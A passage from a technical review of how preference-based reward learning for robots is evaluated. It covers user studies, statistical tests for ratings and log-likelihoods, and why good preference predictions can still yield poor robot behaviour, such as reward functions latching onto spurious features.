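Some later studies by overlapping teams collected only one of the two measures from people. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) relied on held-out log-likelihood in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*. They wanted to learn two reward functions at once from a mixture of answers, without knowing which answer belonged to which function.

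In one user study, 24 people ranked six Lunar Lander trajectories at a time. Before each ranking, the researchers asked them to favour either a soft landing or staying in the air as long as possible. They picked the instruction at random, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and left it out of the learner's data. In the other study, 13 pairs of people ranked videos of a Fetch robot putting a banana on a shelf. The fruit shelf was full, so the robot might knock something off it, and the other two shelves were normally for cooked meals and toys. One person from the pair answered each question, and the learner's data did not identify that person.

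Each participant or pair answered 15 active questions and 15 random ones, plus 10 more random questions for the test. The held-out log-likelihood rose faster with active questions in both studies (p < 0.05 for the area under the learning curve). In Lunar Lander, 9 or 10 active questions were as good as 15 random ones. In the banana task, the two methods ended at a similar level, and the researchers estimated the saving at about 10%.

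Guessing is a useful baseline here too. Six trajectories can come in 720 different orders, so guessing scores −6.58 per ranking in natural logarithms. Myers and colleagues tested two ways of learning from the random questions:

| Average log-likelihood per ranking | Lunar Lander | Banana task |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward functions | −5.91 | −4.70 |
| One reward function, simple method | −8.23 | −5.21 |
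| Guessing (natural logarithms) | −6.58 | −6.58 |

The simple method does worse than guessing in Lunar Lander, although this again depends on the base of the logarithm. In base 2, guessing would score −9.49 and every model would beat it. The simple method adds up the features of each top-ranked trajectory and rescales the weights to length 1. The rescaling fixes the model's confidence regardless of the person's answers, so the poor score may come partly from the scale of the rewards rather than from wrong preferences.

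These user studies show that active questions improved the predictions, but not that anyone would have liked the resulting behaviour. The researchers tested optimised behaviour only in simulated Lunar Lander, because training a policy by trial and error on the real Fetch robot would have been impractical and unsafe. Collecting ratings would not have required such training, since they already had videos of 351 banana trajectories and could have shown people the best one under each learned function. With two functions, it is unclear whose preferences each one describes, a problem that did not arise in the drink study. But both members of a pair could have rated both trajectories, and if the learning had worked, each person should have liked at least one of them.

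Hirota and colleagues, by contrast, measured held-out predictions only in simulation and relied on ratings and surveys in their three user studies. In the first study, ten people typed comments to improve a poor spoon-fetching trajectory until they were satisfied or had reached ten rounds. Some were satisfied early and others took much longer. The robot learned no reward function in this study, so there were no predictions to test.

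The same ten people then took part in the study that compared typed comments with choices between trajectories. The trajectories learned from comments were rated higher over the four rounds (p < 0.05, again for the area under the curve). For the last study, the researchers recruited ten people to comment on either actively chosen or random trajectories. Ratings were slightly higher for the active method, but the difference was far from significant (reported p ≈ 0.33 over the whole session). Its survey scores were also 8.3% higher. Hirota and colleagues conclude that active questions are effective, but these ratings don't support that conclusion.

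They attribute the weak result to the small number of trajectories. Each method showed people 20 trajectories from a set of 32. If neither method repeated a trajectory, the two must have had at least eight in common, and two random selections would share 12.5 on average. The robot would then learn from much the same trajectories with either method.

Held-out judgements would have been particularly useful here. Two methods that find the same favourite among 32 trajectories will get the same rating, even if one predicts the person's other preferences far better. Each participant already gave feedback 40 times, so ten comparisons at the end, like the ten validation questions in the drink study, would have increased the feedback by a quarter.

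## Testing whether a difference is real

In the first drink experiment, 18 people each answered ten validation questions. A test that treats these 180 answers as independent will exaggerate the evidence because, for example, all ten answers from someone who moves the slider erratically will be hard to predict.

If each person gives m answers, and any two answers from the same person have correlation ρ, the variance of the overall average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent answers. With ten answers each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the average of 180 answers is about as precise as the average of 49 independent ones.

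The simplest remedy is to summarise each person's results as one number per method before running any test. The joint log-likelihood used by Wilde and colleagues already does this. Sometimes the independent unit is a group of people. In the banana task of Myers and colleagues, two people trained each learner together, so 26 participants produced 13 independent results.

### Comparing log-likelihoods

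Suppose eight customers try both the slider and the choice buttons. For each customer, we subtract the choice-trained function's log-likelihood from the slider-trained function's and get 12, 3, 8, −2, 15, 5, 40 and 7. Because we compare each customer only with themselves, it doesn't matter that some people are harder to predict than others.

The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error:

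t = average difference / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of people. The slider's average lead is 11 and the standard error is 4.5, so t is 2.4 and p is 0.046. If the 40 had been 100, the average lead would have risen to 18.5, but the standard error would have risen to 11.8 and p to 0.16, so the result would no longer have been significant. Extreme values like this are a risk with log-likelihoods.

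The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is less sensitive to unusually large differences. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. Here the only negative difference is also the smallest, so the sum is 1. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, giving 256 equally likely patterns of signs. Only four are at least as lopsided as this one, so p is 4/256, or 0.016. Changing the 40 to 100 doesn't affect the result. The drawback is that the result is also the same whether the slider did badly or disastrously for a customer, if the rank is the same in both cases. An evaluator should choose between the two tests before seeing the results.

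The bootstrap gives an interval without assuming that the differences are normally distributed. A program draws eight customers at random from the original eight, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It averages their differences, repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. The program has to draw whole customers, because drawing single answers would again treat a customer's answers as independent. With few customers, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. If the differences are roughly normal, it is about 18% narrower than the t-test's interval with 10 customers and 10% narrower with 18.

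Many studies compute the log-likelihood after every training answer. Testing the difference at every point would require many tests, and the researcher could be tempted to report the best one. Taking the area under each person's learning curve, as Hirota and colleagues did with their ratings, gives one number per method to compare. But the area can hide a difference. Suppose one method's log-likelihood is −60, −38 and −34 after 0, 5 and 10 answers, and another's is −60, −42 and −26. Both curves have an average height of −42.5, but the second ends 8 higher. If the robot will only be used after training, the final log-likelihood is the better one to test.

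### Large test sets

Reward models for language models are usually tested on the same prompts, so comparisons between them should be paired as well. Suppose two models get 80% and 82% of 1,865 prompts right. If we treat the results as independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 percentage points, so the 2-point lead is not significant. But suppose the models are mostly right and wrong on the same prompts, with only the better model right on 4% of them and only the worse model right on 2%. The standard error of the paired difference is then 0.57 points, and the lead is 3.5 standard errors.

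That calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. When several comparisons share a prompt or an annotator, the evaluator needs a clustered standard error. If dᵢ is the difference between the models on comparison i and d̄ is the average over all N comparisons, then

standard error = √[Σ_g (Σ_{i in g} (dᵢ − d̄))²] / N

The inner sum adds the deviations within one group g, such as all the comparisons by one annotator. If these deviations tend to have the same sign, they accumulate before being squared, and the standard error grows.

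Correlation among votes from the same person, or among answers to the same prompt, can increase the standard error slightly or substantially. In the Chatbot Arena part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, 6,120 people cast 16,038 votes, an average of 2.6 each. A correlation of 0.2 among each person's votes would increase the standard error by about 15%. The part that tests correctness has 32 answers for each of 2,555 prompts. A correlation of 0.2 among answers to the same prompt would make the standard error 2.7 times as large, and the 81,760 answers would give as much information as about 11,400 independent ones.

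Some data need to be clustered by both prompt and annotator, because each annotator judges many prompts and several annotators judge each prompt. The combined squared standard error is then the one clustered by prompt plus the one clustered by annotator, minus the one that treats each combination of prompt and annotator as a group. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. Sixteen experts judged thousands of AI-written reports for Lv and colleagues, but that is still a small sample of experts.

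### Whether ratings count as numbers

A higher rating is better, but the step from "neutral" (3) to "agree" (4) may not be the same size as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" (5). Averages and t-tests treat the steps as equal.

Norman (2010), in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics*, defends using t-tests and similar methods on Likert ratings. He argues that studies going back to the 1930s show these methods are robust to small samples, non-normal data and ordered categories. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* summarises his case but also reports a more cautious view. Under that view, such tests are acceptable if each group has at least five to ten observations and the data are close to normal, though ratings that average 4.5 out of 5 cannot be very close to normal.

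de Winter and Dodou (2010), in *Five-Point Likert Items*, checked the robustness by simulation. They made up 14 populations of five-point ratings and drew 10,000 pairs of samples for each of 98 combinations. They then compared the t-test with the Mann-Whitney-Wilcoxon test, a rank test for two separate groups. When both samples came from the same population, neither test gave a false positive more than 8% of the time, against a nominal 5%. For most combinations, the two tests were also about equally good at detecting real differences.

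The exceptions matter for robot studies, where ratings often cluster at the top of the scale. In one population, 90% of the ratings were 5. When both samples of ten came from this population, the t-test gave a false positive only 0.8% of the time. But in 75% of trials it missed the difference between this population, which averaged 4.85, and one that averaged 4.45. The rank test missed it in 69%.

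Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, reach the opposite conclusion from Norman. They surveyed 68 psychology articles that analysed ordinal data, and all of them treated the categories as numbers. They show that treating them this way can produce false positives, hide real differences or reverse the order of two conditions.

A reversal is easy to construct. Suppose each person has an opinion on a continuous scale and reports the nearest whole number from 1 to 5, so that anything above 4.5 becomes a 5. Opinions of method A's deliveries average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and opinions of method B's average 4.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

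| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1% | 4% | 11% | 21% | 63% | 4.41 |
| Method B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 41% | 58% | 4.57 |

Customers have a higher average opinion of method A but give it a lower average rating, because the scale caps the ratings of its most enthusiastic customers while recording the low opinions of its most disappointed ones in full. The same effect can produce false positives. If the average opinion of A were 4.6, the same as B's, its average rating would be 4.19, and a large enough study would find a significant difference between the two methods' ratings.

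The simulations by de Winter and Dodou don't contradict this. The reversal can happen only when the two sets of opinions differ in spread, and de Winter and Dodou counted false positives only when both samples came from the same population. A t-test is therefore reasonable evidence that two sets of ratings differ somehow, but weaker evidence about which method people prefer.

Liddell and Kruschke's answer is also debatable for a robot. Nobody observes the opinions above 4.5, so the claim that A is better depends on assuming that they follow a normal curve. In the ratings, A delights slightly more customers than B but leaves 16% of customers neutral or worse, compared with 1% for B, so a restaurant might well prefer B.

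Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, consider this problem more basic. They advise researchers to first check whether one distribution is better throughout, meaning that at every point on the scale it has at least as large a share of ratings above that point. If so, any sensible summary will give the same order. If not, as with A and B, both averages and rank tests can mislead. Their method uses Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one model over another, to choose between four cases: identical distributions, a constant shift, one distribution better throughout, and no consistent order. With 18 people, reporting how many gave each rating would already help.

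### Ordinal mixed models

Liddell and Kruschke recommend the ordered-probit model, which estimates the cut-offs between categories from the data. When each person rates several behaviours, the model also needs a term for how generous that person is:

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − bx − u)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and τₖ is the cut-off between ratings k and k + 1. The variable x is 1 for the slider and 0 for the choices, b is the effect of the slider, and u is the person's generosity, which varies around zero across people. Models with such a term are called mixed models. Suppose the top cut-off and b are both 0.5. For someone of average generosity, the slider raises the chance of a 5 from 31% to 50%. For a generous person with u = 1, it raises the chance from 69% to 84%. The same effect therefore moves the ratings less when a person already rates most things highly.

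*Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019) is a tutorial on fitting these models with free software. To handle the reversal above, the model must also let the spread of opinions differ between methods. That is a lot to estimate from the drink study's 54 ratings in the first experiment and 28 in the second. A Bayesian version would still give an answer, but that answer could depend heavily on the prior.

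### Paired ratings and ties

Derrick and White (2017), in *Comparing two samples from an individual Likert question*, simulated the usual design of robot studies, in which the same people rate both methods on a five-point item. The table gives the chance of detecting a difference when the typical rating is neutral for one method and one step higher for the other, and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.75.

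| Test | 10 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 40% | 75% |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank, usual version | 30% | 71% |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank, Pratt's version | 42% | 74% |
| t-test for separate groups | 8% | 23% |

Ignoring the pairing is the worst mistake. The usual Wilcoxon signed-rank test drops everyone who gave both methods the same rating, which makes it less sensitive. These ties will be common with a five-point item, especially when two methods choose the same trajectory. If fewer than six people rated the two methods differently, the exact two-sided test cannot reach p < 0.05, even if they all favoured the same method.

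Pratt's version ranks the zero differences with the rest, then drops them. Suppose eight people have differences of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and −3. If the zeros are dropped before ranking, each 1 has an average rank of 2 and the −3 has rank 4, so the −3 counts twice as much as each 1. Pratt's version gives each 1 an average rank of 6 and the −3 a rank of 8, so the −3 counts only a third more.

The paired t-test kept its false positives close to 5% in nearly all of these simulations. Meek, Ozgur and Dunning, in *Comparison of the t vs. Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Test for Likert Scale Data*, had found too many false positives from the t-test in samples of 5 to 15. The results may differ because Meek and colleagues tested single sets of ratings, which can be lopsided, whereas the differences between two equally good methods are spread evenly around zero. Derrick and White assumed equally spaced categories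 and equally varied opinions, so their results do not answer Liddell and Kruschke's objection.

### Common faults in robot studies

In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) examined 110 papers with Likert-type ratings from the main conference on human-robot interaction between 2016 and 2019. Only three used well-designed scales and tested them properly.

More than half of the papers did not check the assumptions behind their tests. In 37%, the scale's design was questionable, for example because it had too few items. Averages and standard deviations of single items appeared in 31%, and 21% used t-tests or similar tests on single items without checking for skew or stating their assumptions.

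These figures count departures from recommended practice, not false conclusions. Schrum and colleagues say that their review refutes none of the papers, and Norman would not accept all of their criteria. The drink study also falls short of those criteria, because Wilde and colleagues used one item and reported its average. The single item is easier to defend than the average. Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four items for complex attitudes such as trust, but they cite research that found one item sufficient for something concrete, such as how much a person likes a particular product. Whether a delivery fits someone's preferences is closer to liking a product than to trust.

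### Several tests at once

Wilde and colleagues' two experiments allow eight pairwise comparisons of methods, three for each measure in the first experiment and one for each measure in the second. If all the methods were equally good and the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one result with p < 0.05 would be 34%.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real differences. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result that is not significant. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, Bonferroni gives 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12, so only one is significant at the 0.05 level. Holm gives 0.03, 0.04 and 0.04, so all three are significant.

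Schrum and colleagues found that 11% of the papers tested several items for the same hypothesis without correcting for multiple comparisons. When they applied a Bonferroni correction to these papers, an average of 40% of the reported results were no longer significant.

Researchers often disagree about which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. The drink study's log-likelihood results, all with p < 0.001, remain significant after correction for all eight tests. The higher ratings for active questions, with p at about 0.05, do not remain significant after correction for even two. One can argue that this difference needs no correction, since the researchers had predicted it and tested it once.

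An evaluator with two measures should also decide in advance what will count as success. If a method counts as better when either the log-likelihood or the rating improves, it has two chances to succeed by luck, so the tests need a correction for multiple comparisons. They need no correction if both measures must improve.

### The slider and the choices again

We can put intervals on the drink study's most puzzling result. Wilde and colleagues published averages and standard errors but not each person's scores, so the intervals below treat the two methods as if separate groups had tried them. The standard error of a difference is then the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. For the ratings with random questions, it is √(0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.36. Multiplying by 2.11, the t-value for 18 people, gives a margin of about 0.8.

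| Slider minus choice | Difference | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, random questions (18 people) | −0.3 | −1.1 to 0.5 |
| Log-likelihood, random questions | 15.0 | 6 to 24 |
| Rating, active questions (14 people) | 0.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 |
| Log-likelihood, active questions | 17.2 | 10 to 24 |

The slider's lead in log-likelihood is clearly above zero. The rating result is inconclusive, which is not evidence that the two methods are equally good. With random questions, customers might like the choice-trained deliveries better by a full point on a five-point scale, or the slider-trained ones better by half a point.

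The true intervals are probably narrower, because people who rate one delivery highly tend to rate others highly too. The published p-value for active against random slider questions gives a rough estimate of how much narrower. The ratings were 4.2 ± 0.2 and 3.6 ± 0.3, which would give a p-value of about 0.12 if they came from separate groups of people. If the reported value of about 0.05 came from a paired t-test, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of about 0.4. The same correlation between slider and choice ratings would narrow the interval for random questions to between −0.9 and 0.3, which still includes zero. The difference would be significant only if the correlation were above 0.9.

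In the mini-golf study of Bıyık and colleagues, the two methods with equal accuracy had average ratings 1.7 points apart. Treating the two sets of ratings as separate groups gives an interval for the difference from −0.5 to 3.9. This includes zero, so the ratings alone do not establish a difference.

### What a small study can detect

The power of a test is the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 68 papers with human experiments from two robotics conferences. Only five reported a power analysis, and three of those had used it to plan the number of participants.

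The table gives the smallest difference that a paired t-test can detect with 80% power at p < 0.05. The middle column shows it in standard deviations of the paired differences. The last column converts it to rating points using a standard deviation of 1.2, which follows from the correlation of 0.4 estimated above.

| Participants | Standard deviations | Points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
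| 10 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| 14 | 0.81 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 0.70 | 0.8 |

A real difference of 0.3 points between the ratings for the slider and the choices would have been significant in the first experiment, which had 18 people, only about one time in six. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 128 people. The experiment was large enough to detect the difference in log-likelihood, because a p-value below 0.001 with 18 people means that the average difference was more than 0.9 standard deviations.

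Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. Bartlett and colleagues point out that the effects found in small studies tend to be larger than the real ones. With 18 people and a standard deviation of 1.2, a difference must be at least 0.6 points to be significant. If the real difference is 0.3, every significant result in the right direction will be at least double the real difference.

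A study needs fewer people if each person tries both methods. In an example from Bartlett and colleagues, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 128 people split into separate groups, but only 34 if everyone tries both methods and the two scores have a correlation of 0.5.

### Showing that two methods are equally good

An evaluator may want to show that an easier method is as good as a harder one. A large p-value doesn't show this, because a very small study would nearly always produce one. Equivalence testing requires a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The evaluator then tests whether the difference is above minus the margin and whether it is below plus the margin, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between those two limits.

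Suppose we had chosen to call the slider and the choices equivalent if their average ratings differed by less than 0.5 points. With random questions, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 0.3 if we treat the ratings as separate groups, and from −0.8 to 0.2 if we use the correlation of 0.4. Neither interval lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5, so the experiment does not show equivalence. If the methods really were equal, an experiment with about 50 people would have an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

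With a margin of 1 point, the same data would pass. The evaluator therefore has to fix the margin before seeing the results and justify it, which can be done using the ratings of reference behaviours. If customers rate their favourite delivery 2 points above a random one, a margin of 0.5 allows a method to lose a quarter of that benefit, which some evaluators would already consider too much.

Sometimes a difference matters in only one direction. Since the slider predicts answers better, it may be enough to show that its deliveries are not noticeably worse. With a margin of 0.5, this requires only that the lower end of the 90% interval be above −0.5, but here it is −0.8.

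A margin is just as useful with very large test sets, where tiny differences become significant. Suppose two reward models differ by 0.7 percentage points in accuracy on 16,000 comparisons, with a clustered standard error of 0.29 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 1.3 points, so the difference is significant. If the evaluator decided beforehand that differences under 2 points are unimportant, the models are also equivalent, and the evaluator can choose between them on other grounds, such as cost.

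## Why good predictions and good behaviour come apart

Suppose a robot can make four deliveries, A, B, C and D, with true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The test set contains all six possible pairs, and the customer always prefers the delivery with the higher true reward. The table compares two learned reward models with the true rewards, using the Bradley-Terry model to calculate the log-likelihoods.

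| | A | B | C | D | Log-likelihood | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.24 | A |
| Model one | 1.9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.98 | B |
| Model two | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.23 | A |

Model one orders five of the six pairs correctly. Its one mistake is to score B slightly above A, which lowers its log-likelihood by 0.74. Model two gives B, C and D the same score, which lowers its log-likelihood by 0.69 for each of the three pairs among them. Model one therefore predicts better overall, but because its mistake involves A, the best delivery, the robot chooses B. With model two, the robot chooses A.

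If the customer answered as noisily as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, rather than with perfect consistency, model one would still have the higher expected log-likelihood, at −2.93 compared with −3.53 for model two.

In a fifth delivery, E, the robot knocks a hot pan off the stove. Its true reward is −5, but model one gives it 4. No test pair includes E, so model one's log-likelihood is still −1.98, yet the robot now chooses E. Four more test pairs, comparing E with each of the other deliveries, would have lowered the log-likelihood to −13.39, far below the −6.93 for guessing on all ten pairs.

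A small random test can easily miss a delivery like E. Ten random pairs from the drink study's 120 trajectories have only about a 15% chance of including any particular trajectory, while the optimiser scores all 120.

### An average and a single choice

A set of 45 trajectories contains 990 pairs, only 44 of which include the best trajectory. A reward function can therefore get better at predicting preferences for most pairs while getting worse at identifying the best trajectory.

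Optimisation also tends to select overrated options. Suppose all 120 drink deliveries were equally good, and the learned rewards had independent, normally distributed errors that averaged zero. The highest learned reward would still be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. When the deliveries differ in quality, a bad one with a large error can get the highest learned reward.

Hirota and colleagues found a mismatch between predictions and behaviour in two simulators. In one, a robot arm had to lift a cube without getting too close to a bottle, and in the other, an arm had to press a button. Five simulated users taught the first robot and three taught the second. Each user had random weights on features such as speed and height. One of the learners was a neural network trained on choices between random pairs of trajectories.

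As the answers came in, the researchers tracked the cross-entropy between the user's true choice probabilities and the predicted ones, where lower is better. They also tracked the true reward of the test trajectory that the network scored highest. In both simulators, the cross-entropy kept improving while this true reward fell.

Hirota and colleagues suggest that learning the user's average preferences made the network worse at judging the best trajectory, which they call an edge case. This explanation is plausible, but they do not report which pairs the network got wrong.

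Learners trained on typed comments did better on both measures, but the simulation may exaggerate this advantage. The simulated users wrote their comments by comparing the trajectory they saw with their own best one, so a comment such as "move higher" pointed towards the best trajectory, while a choice between two random trajectories might reveal very little about it. Real people may not have a best trajectory in mind when they comment.

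### Questions about the best options

The choice of training questions can produce the opposite mismatch, in which behaviour is good but predictions are weaker. One of the learners that Wilde and colleagues simulated asked maximum-regret questions. For each pair of plausible weight vectors, it found the best trajectory under each vector and calculated how much reward a customer with that vector would lose by getting the other trajectory. It added the two losses, multiplied the sum by the posterior probabilities of both vectors, and asked about the pair of trajectories with the highest result.

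A milk lover has weights of +2 on milk and −1 on speed. The juice lover and the milk lover would each lose 2 by getting the other's drink, so asking whether a customer prefers slow juice or slow milk is valuable. The juice lover and the speed hater both want slow juice, so neither would lose anything by getting the other's delivery. The robot therefore has no reason to ask a question that distinguishes the juice lover from the speed hater, even though they would often disagree about fast juice and slow water.

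The table shows results from the simulated driving task, where the users answered with a slider.

| Questions | Relative reward after 5 answers | Relative reward after 20 | Alignment after 5 | Alignment after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum regret | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Information gain | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Random | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.77 |

After five answers, maximum-regret questions led to the best driving. After 20, the driving was optimal, but the learned weights were no more accurate than those learned from random questions. In separate runs of the same task, the learner that asked maximum-regret questions also predicted random pairs less well than the one that asked random questions.

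Both measures are valid here. Maximum-regret questions suit a robot that needs to find one good behaviour quickly. Information-gain questions are better if the robot also has to predict how a customer would choose between two mediocre options.

### Different weights, same behaviour

The juice lover and the speed hater want the same delivery, as does anyone else who puts a positive weight on juice, a negative weight on speed and no weight on anything else. The juice lover's weights (1, −0.01) and the speed hater's weights (0.01, −1) have an alignment of 0.02, but a robot that learned one set instead of the other would still earn a relative reward of 1.

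Wilde and Alonso-Mora explain that this happens whenever a planner picks from a finite list. Almost every trajectory it returns is the best one for a whole region of weights, so the reward stays constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries. Similar effects occur in continuous planning. A robot going round an obstacle may take the tightest path on one side for a wide range of weights and switch sides only when the weight on path length is high enough.

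Some tasks are so easy that almost any weights produce good behaviour. In two of the five driving scenarios that Wilde and Alonso-Mora illustrate, nearly all the random weight vectors they tried led to near-optimal driving for four of the five simulated users.

Easy tasks also make learning methods look more alike than they are. In the driving simulations of Wilde and colleagues, the average relative reward was already about 0.5 before the robot asked its first question, although the average alignment was about zero. After 20 questions, the six combinations of answer format and question type had relative rewards between 0.93 and 1.00, but alignments between 0.63 and 0.90. User ratings would probably have differed as little as the relative rewards. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the drink task was too easy to show a difference between the slider and the choices.

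An evaluator doesn't need to ask anyone more questions to check whether the robot's behaviour has settled. They can draw 100 weight vectors from the posterior, find the best trajectory for each, and count how many lead to each result. If 95 of them lead to the same delivery, the robot's behaviour has probably settled, even if the weights are still uncertain. Repeating the check with weights drawn from the prior shows how easy the task was before any preferences were collected.

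### Small errors and new settings

Wilde and Alonso-Mora use a robot that follows Dubins paths to illustrate the effect of small errors in the weights. Dubins paths are routes made of straight lines and circular arcs, for a vehicle that cannot turn on the spot. The user wants a path that is both short and smooth, and gives each a weight of 0.5. The table compares two estimates of these weights when the robot drives to two goals.

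| Estimated weights (shortness, smoothness) | Alignment | Regret, first goal | Regret, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.00 |

The two estimates are equally far from the true weights. Overweighting shortness is much more harmful than overweighting smoothness for the first goal, but harmless for the second. The alignment doesn't predict either result, and someone who tested only the first goal would have picked the wrong estimate for the second.

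Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove two general versions of this. Their first theorem is that at any alignment below 1, the robot can lose an unlimited amount of reward. Suppose the true weights are (0.50, 0.50) and the learned ones are (0.51, 0.49), which gives an alignment of 0.9998. The robot can stay put, with features (0, 0), or take a trajectory with features (100, −104). The trajectory's true reward is −2, but its learned reward is 0.04, so the robot takes it. If the trajectory's features were 100 times larger, the robot would still take it and lose 200.

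The example needs ever larger features, so the theorem is less alarming for tasks where the features have fixed limits. The robot's chosen trajectory scores at least as high under the learned weights as the truly best one, which means that

regret ≤ ‖w\* − ŵ‖ × ‖φ(best) − φ(chosen)‖

Here w\* and ŵ are the true and learned weights, and φ is a trajectory's feature vector. If both weight vectors have length 1, an alignment of 0.98 means they are 0.2 apart. In the drink task, the features of any two deliveries are at most √7, or about 2.65, apart, so the regret is at most 0.2 × 2.65 = 0.53. That could still be a noticeable loss.

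The second theorem shows that even if the relative reward is close to 1 in the training setting, in some test settings it is only guaranteed to be at least 0. Wilde and Alonso-Mora give the example of a robot that carries dishes around a kitchen and has to balance path length against the risk of collision. If the training kitchen is nearly empty, the robot can do well with almost any weight on collisions, but a weight that works there could be disastrous in a crowded kitchen.

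The researchers tested random weights in three tasks to see how common these problems are. One task used the trajectories from the drink study. They drew 100 weight vectors, treated some of them as simulated users' true weights, and used all 100 as estimates. Forty repetitions gave them 1,000 combinations of user and setting for each task. The table shows the average correlations, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

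| | Navigation | Driving | Serving drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and relative reward | 0.41 (−0.30 to 0.96) | 0.45 (−0.39 to 0.96) | 0.45 (−0.06 to 0.87) |
| Relative reward in training and test settings | 0.44 (−0.50 to 0.97) | 0.48 (−0.57 to 0.90) | 0.80 (−0.21 to 1.00) |

Better weight estimates usually produced better behaviour, but the relationship was weak and sometimes reversed. For one navigation user, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the normalised reward. In the drink task, estimates that did well in one setting generally did well in others, though not for every user. The estimates were random, so the correlations describe the tasks, not how any learning method would perform.

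A user's rating, like relative reward, applies only to one behaviour in one setting. Someone who gives the robot a 5 in their own kitchen has not rated what it would do in another kitchen. Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend using several test settings and suggest deliberately searching for difficult ones. They also propose, but have not tested, adjusting the weights after learning so that the robot keeps its reward in the training setting but does as well as possible in the worst test setting.

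### Features that only happen to fit

Model one gave too high a reward to delivery E, which nobody had compared with anything. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows how a reward function can make such errors despite plenty of data and excellent test accuracy. In its three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

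The researchers knew the true reward in each task. They trained a good policy on it, then produced better and worse trajectories by mixing random actions into its behaviour. A program used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs, and a neural network learned a reward function from these labels. The researchers then trained a new policy by trial and error to score highly under the learned reward.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
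|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The test pairs came from 60 new trajectories, so the network had not just memorised the answers. The policy training had not failed either, because in every task the learned reward was higher for the unsuccessful policy than for the successful one. In the reaching task, for example, the unsuccessful policy scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4.

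In most of the feeding robot's trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network could therefore predict the preferences well from the signed distance, which is 10 for a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 for a spoon at the mouth and −10 for a spoon 10 cm behind it. The network learned that a smaller signed distance is better, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

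In the reaching task, fast rotation happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards in the training data. The arm learned to fold up and spin much faster than it ever had in that data, which turned a small error in the reward function into a large learned reward. Evaluation on the test pairs could not detect this because they contained no spinning arms. The training data were also less varied than the number of pairs suggests, since 324 trajectories are enough to make 52,326 pairs.

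Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the joint angles and their speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help the feeding robot, whose main problem was a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. When the network could not observe the food, which was also relevant, the feeding policy succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when it could. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

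Mistakes in the preference labels made the policies worse, often without lowering the test accuracy. Some reward networks with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5% that had learned from less data. Tien and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true ones using EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of situations. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true rewards than those learned from perfect labels in situations from the training data, but further away in the situations that the new policies reached.

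These experiments used simulated preferences, so they do not show how often the problem occurs with real people. But a larger test set of the same kind would not have revealed it. An evaluator would have needed comparisons that included the spinning arm or the spoon behind the head, and getting those requires optimising the reward function first and then asking people about the resulting behaviour.

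Such comparisons can also go back into the training data. Tien and colleagues consider repeated rounds of questions promising, but tested them only briefly. They also tried penalising the policy for leaving the situations in the training data, which made the behaviour even worse. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), people also give reasons for their choices. If someone says they chose a trajectory because the spoon reached the mouth, the learned reward is less likely to credit the speed of the arm. Adding these reasons significantly reduced the reliance on misleading features.

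### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

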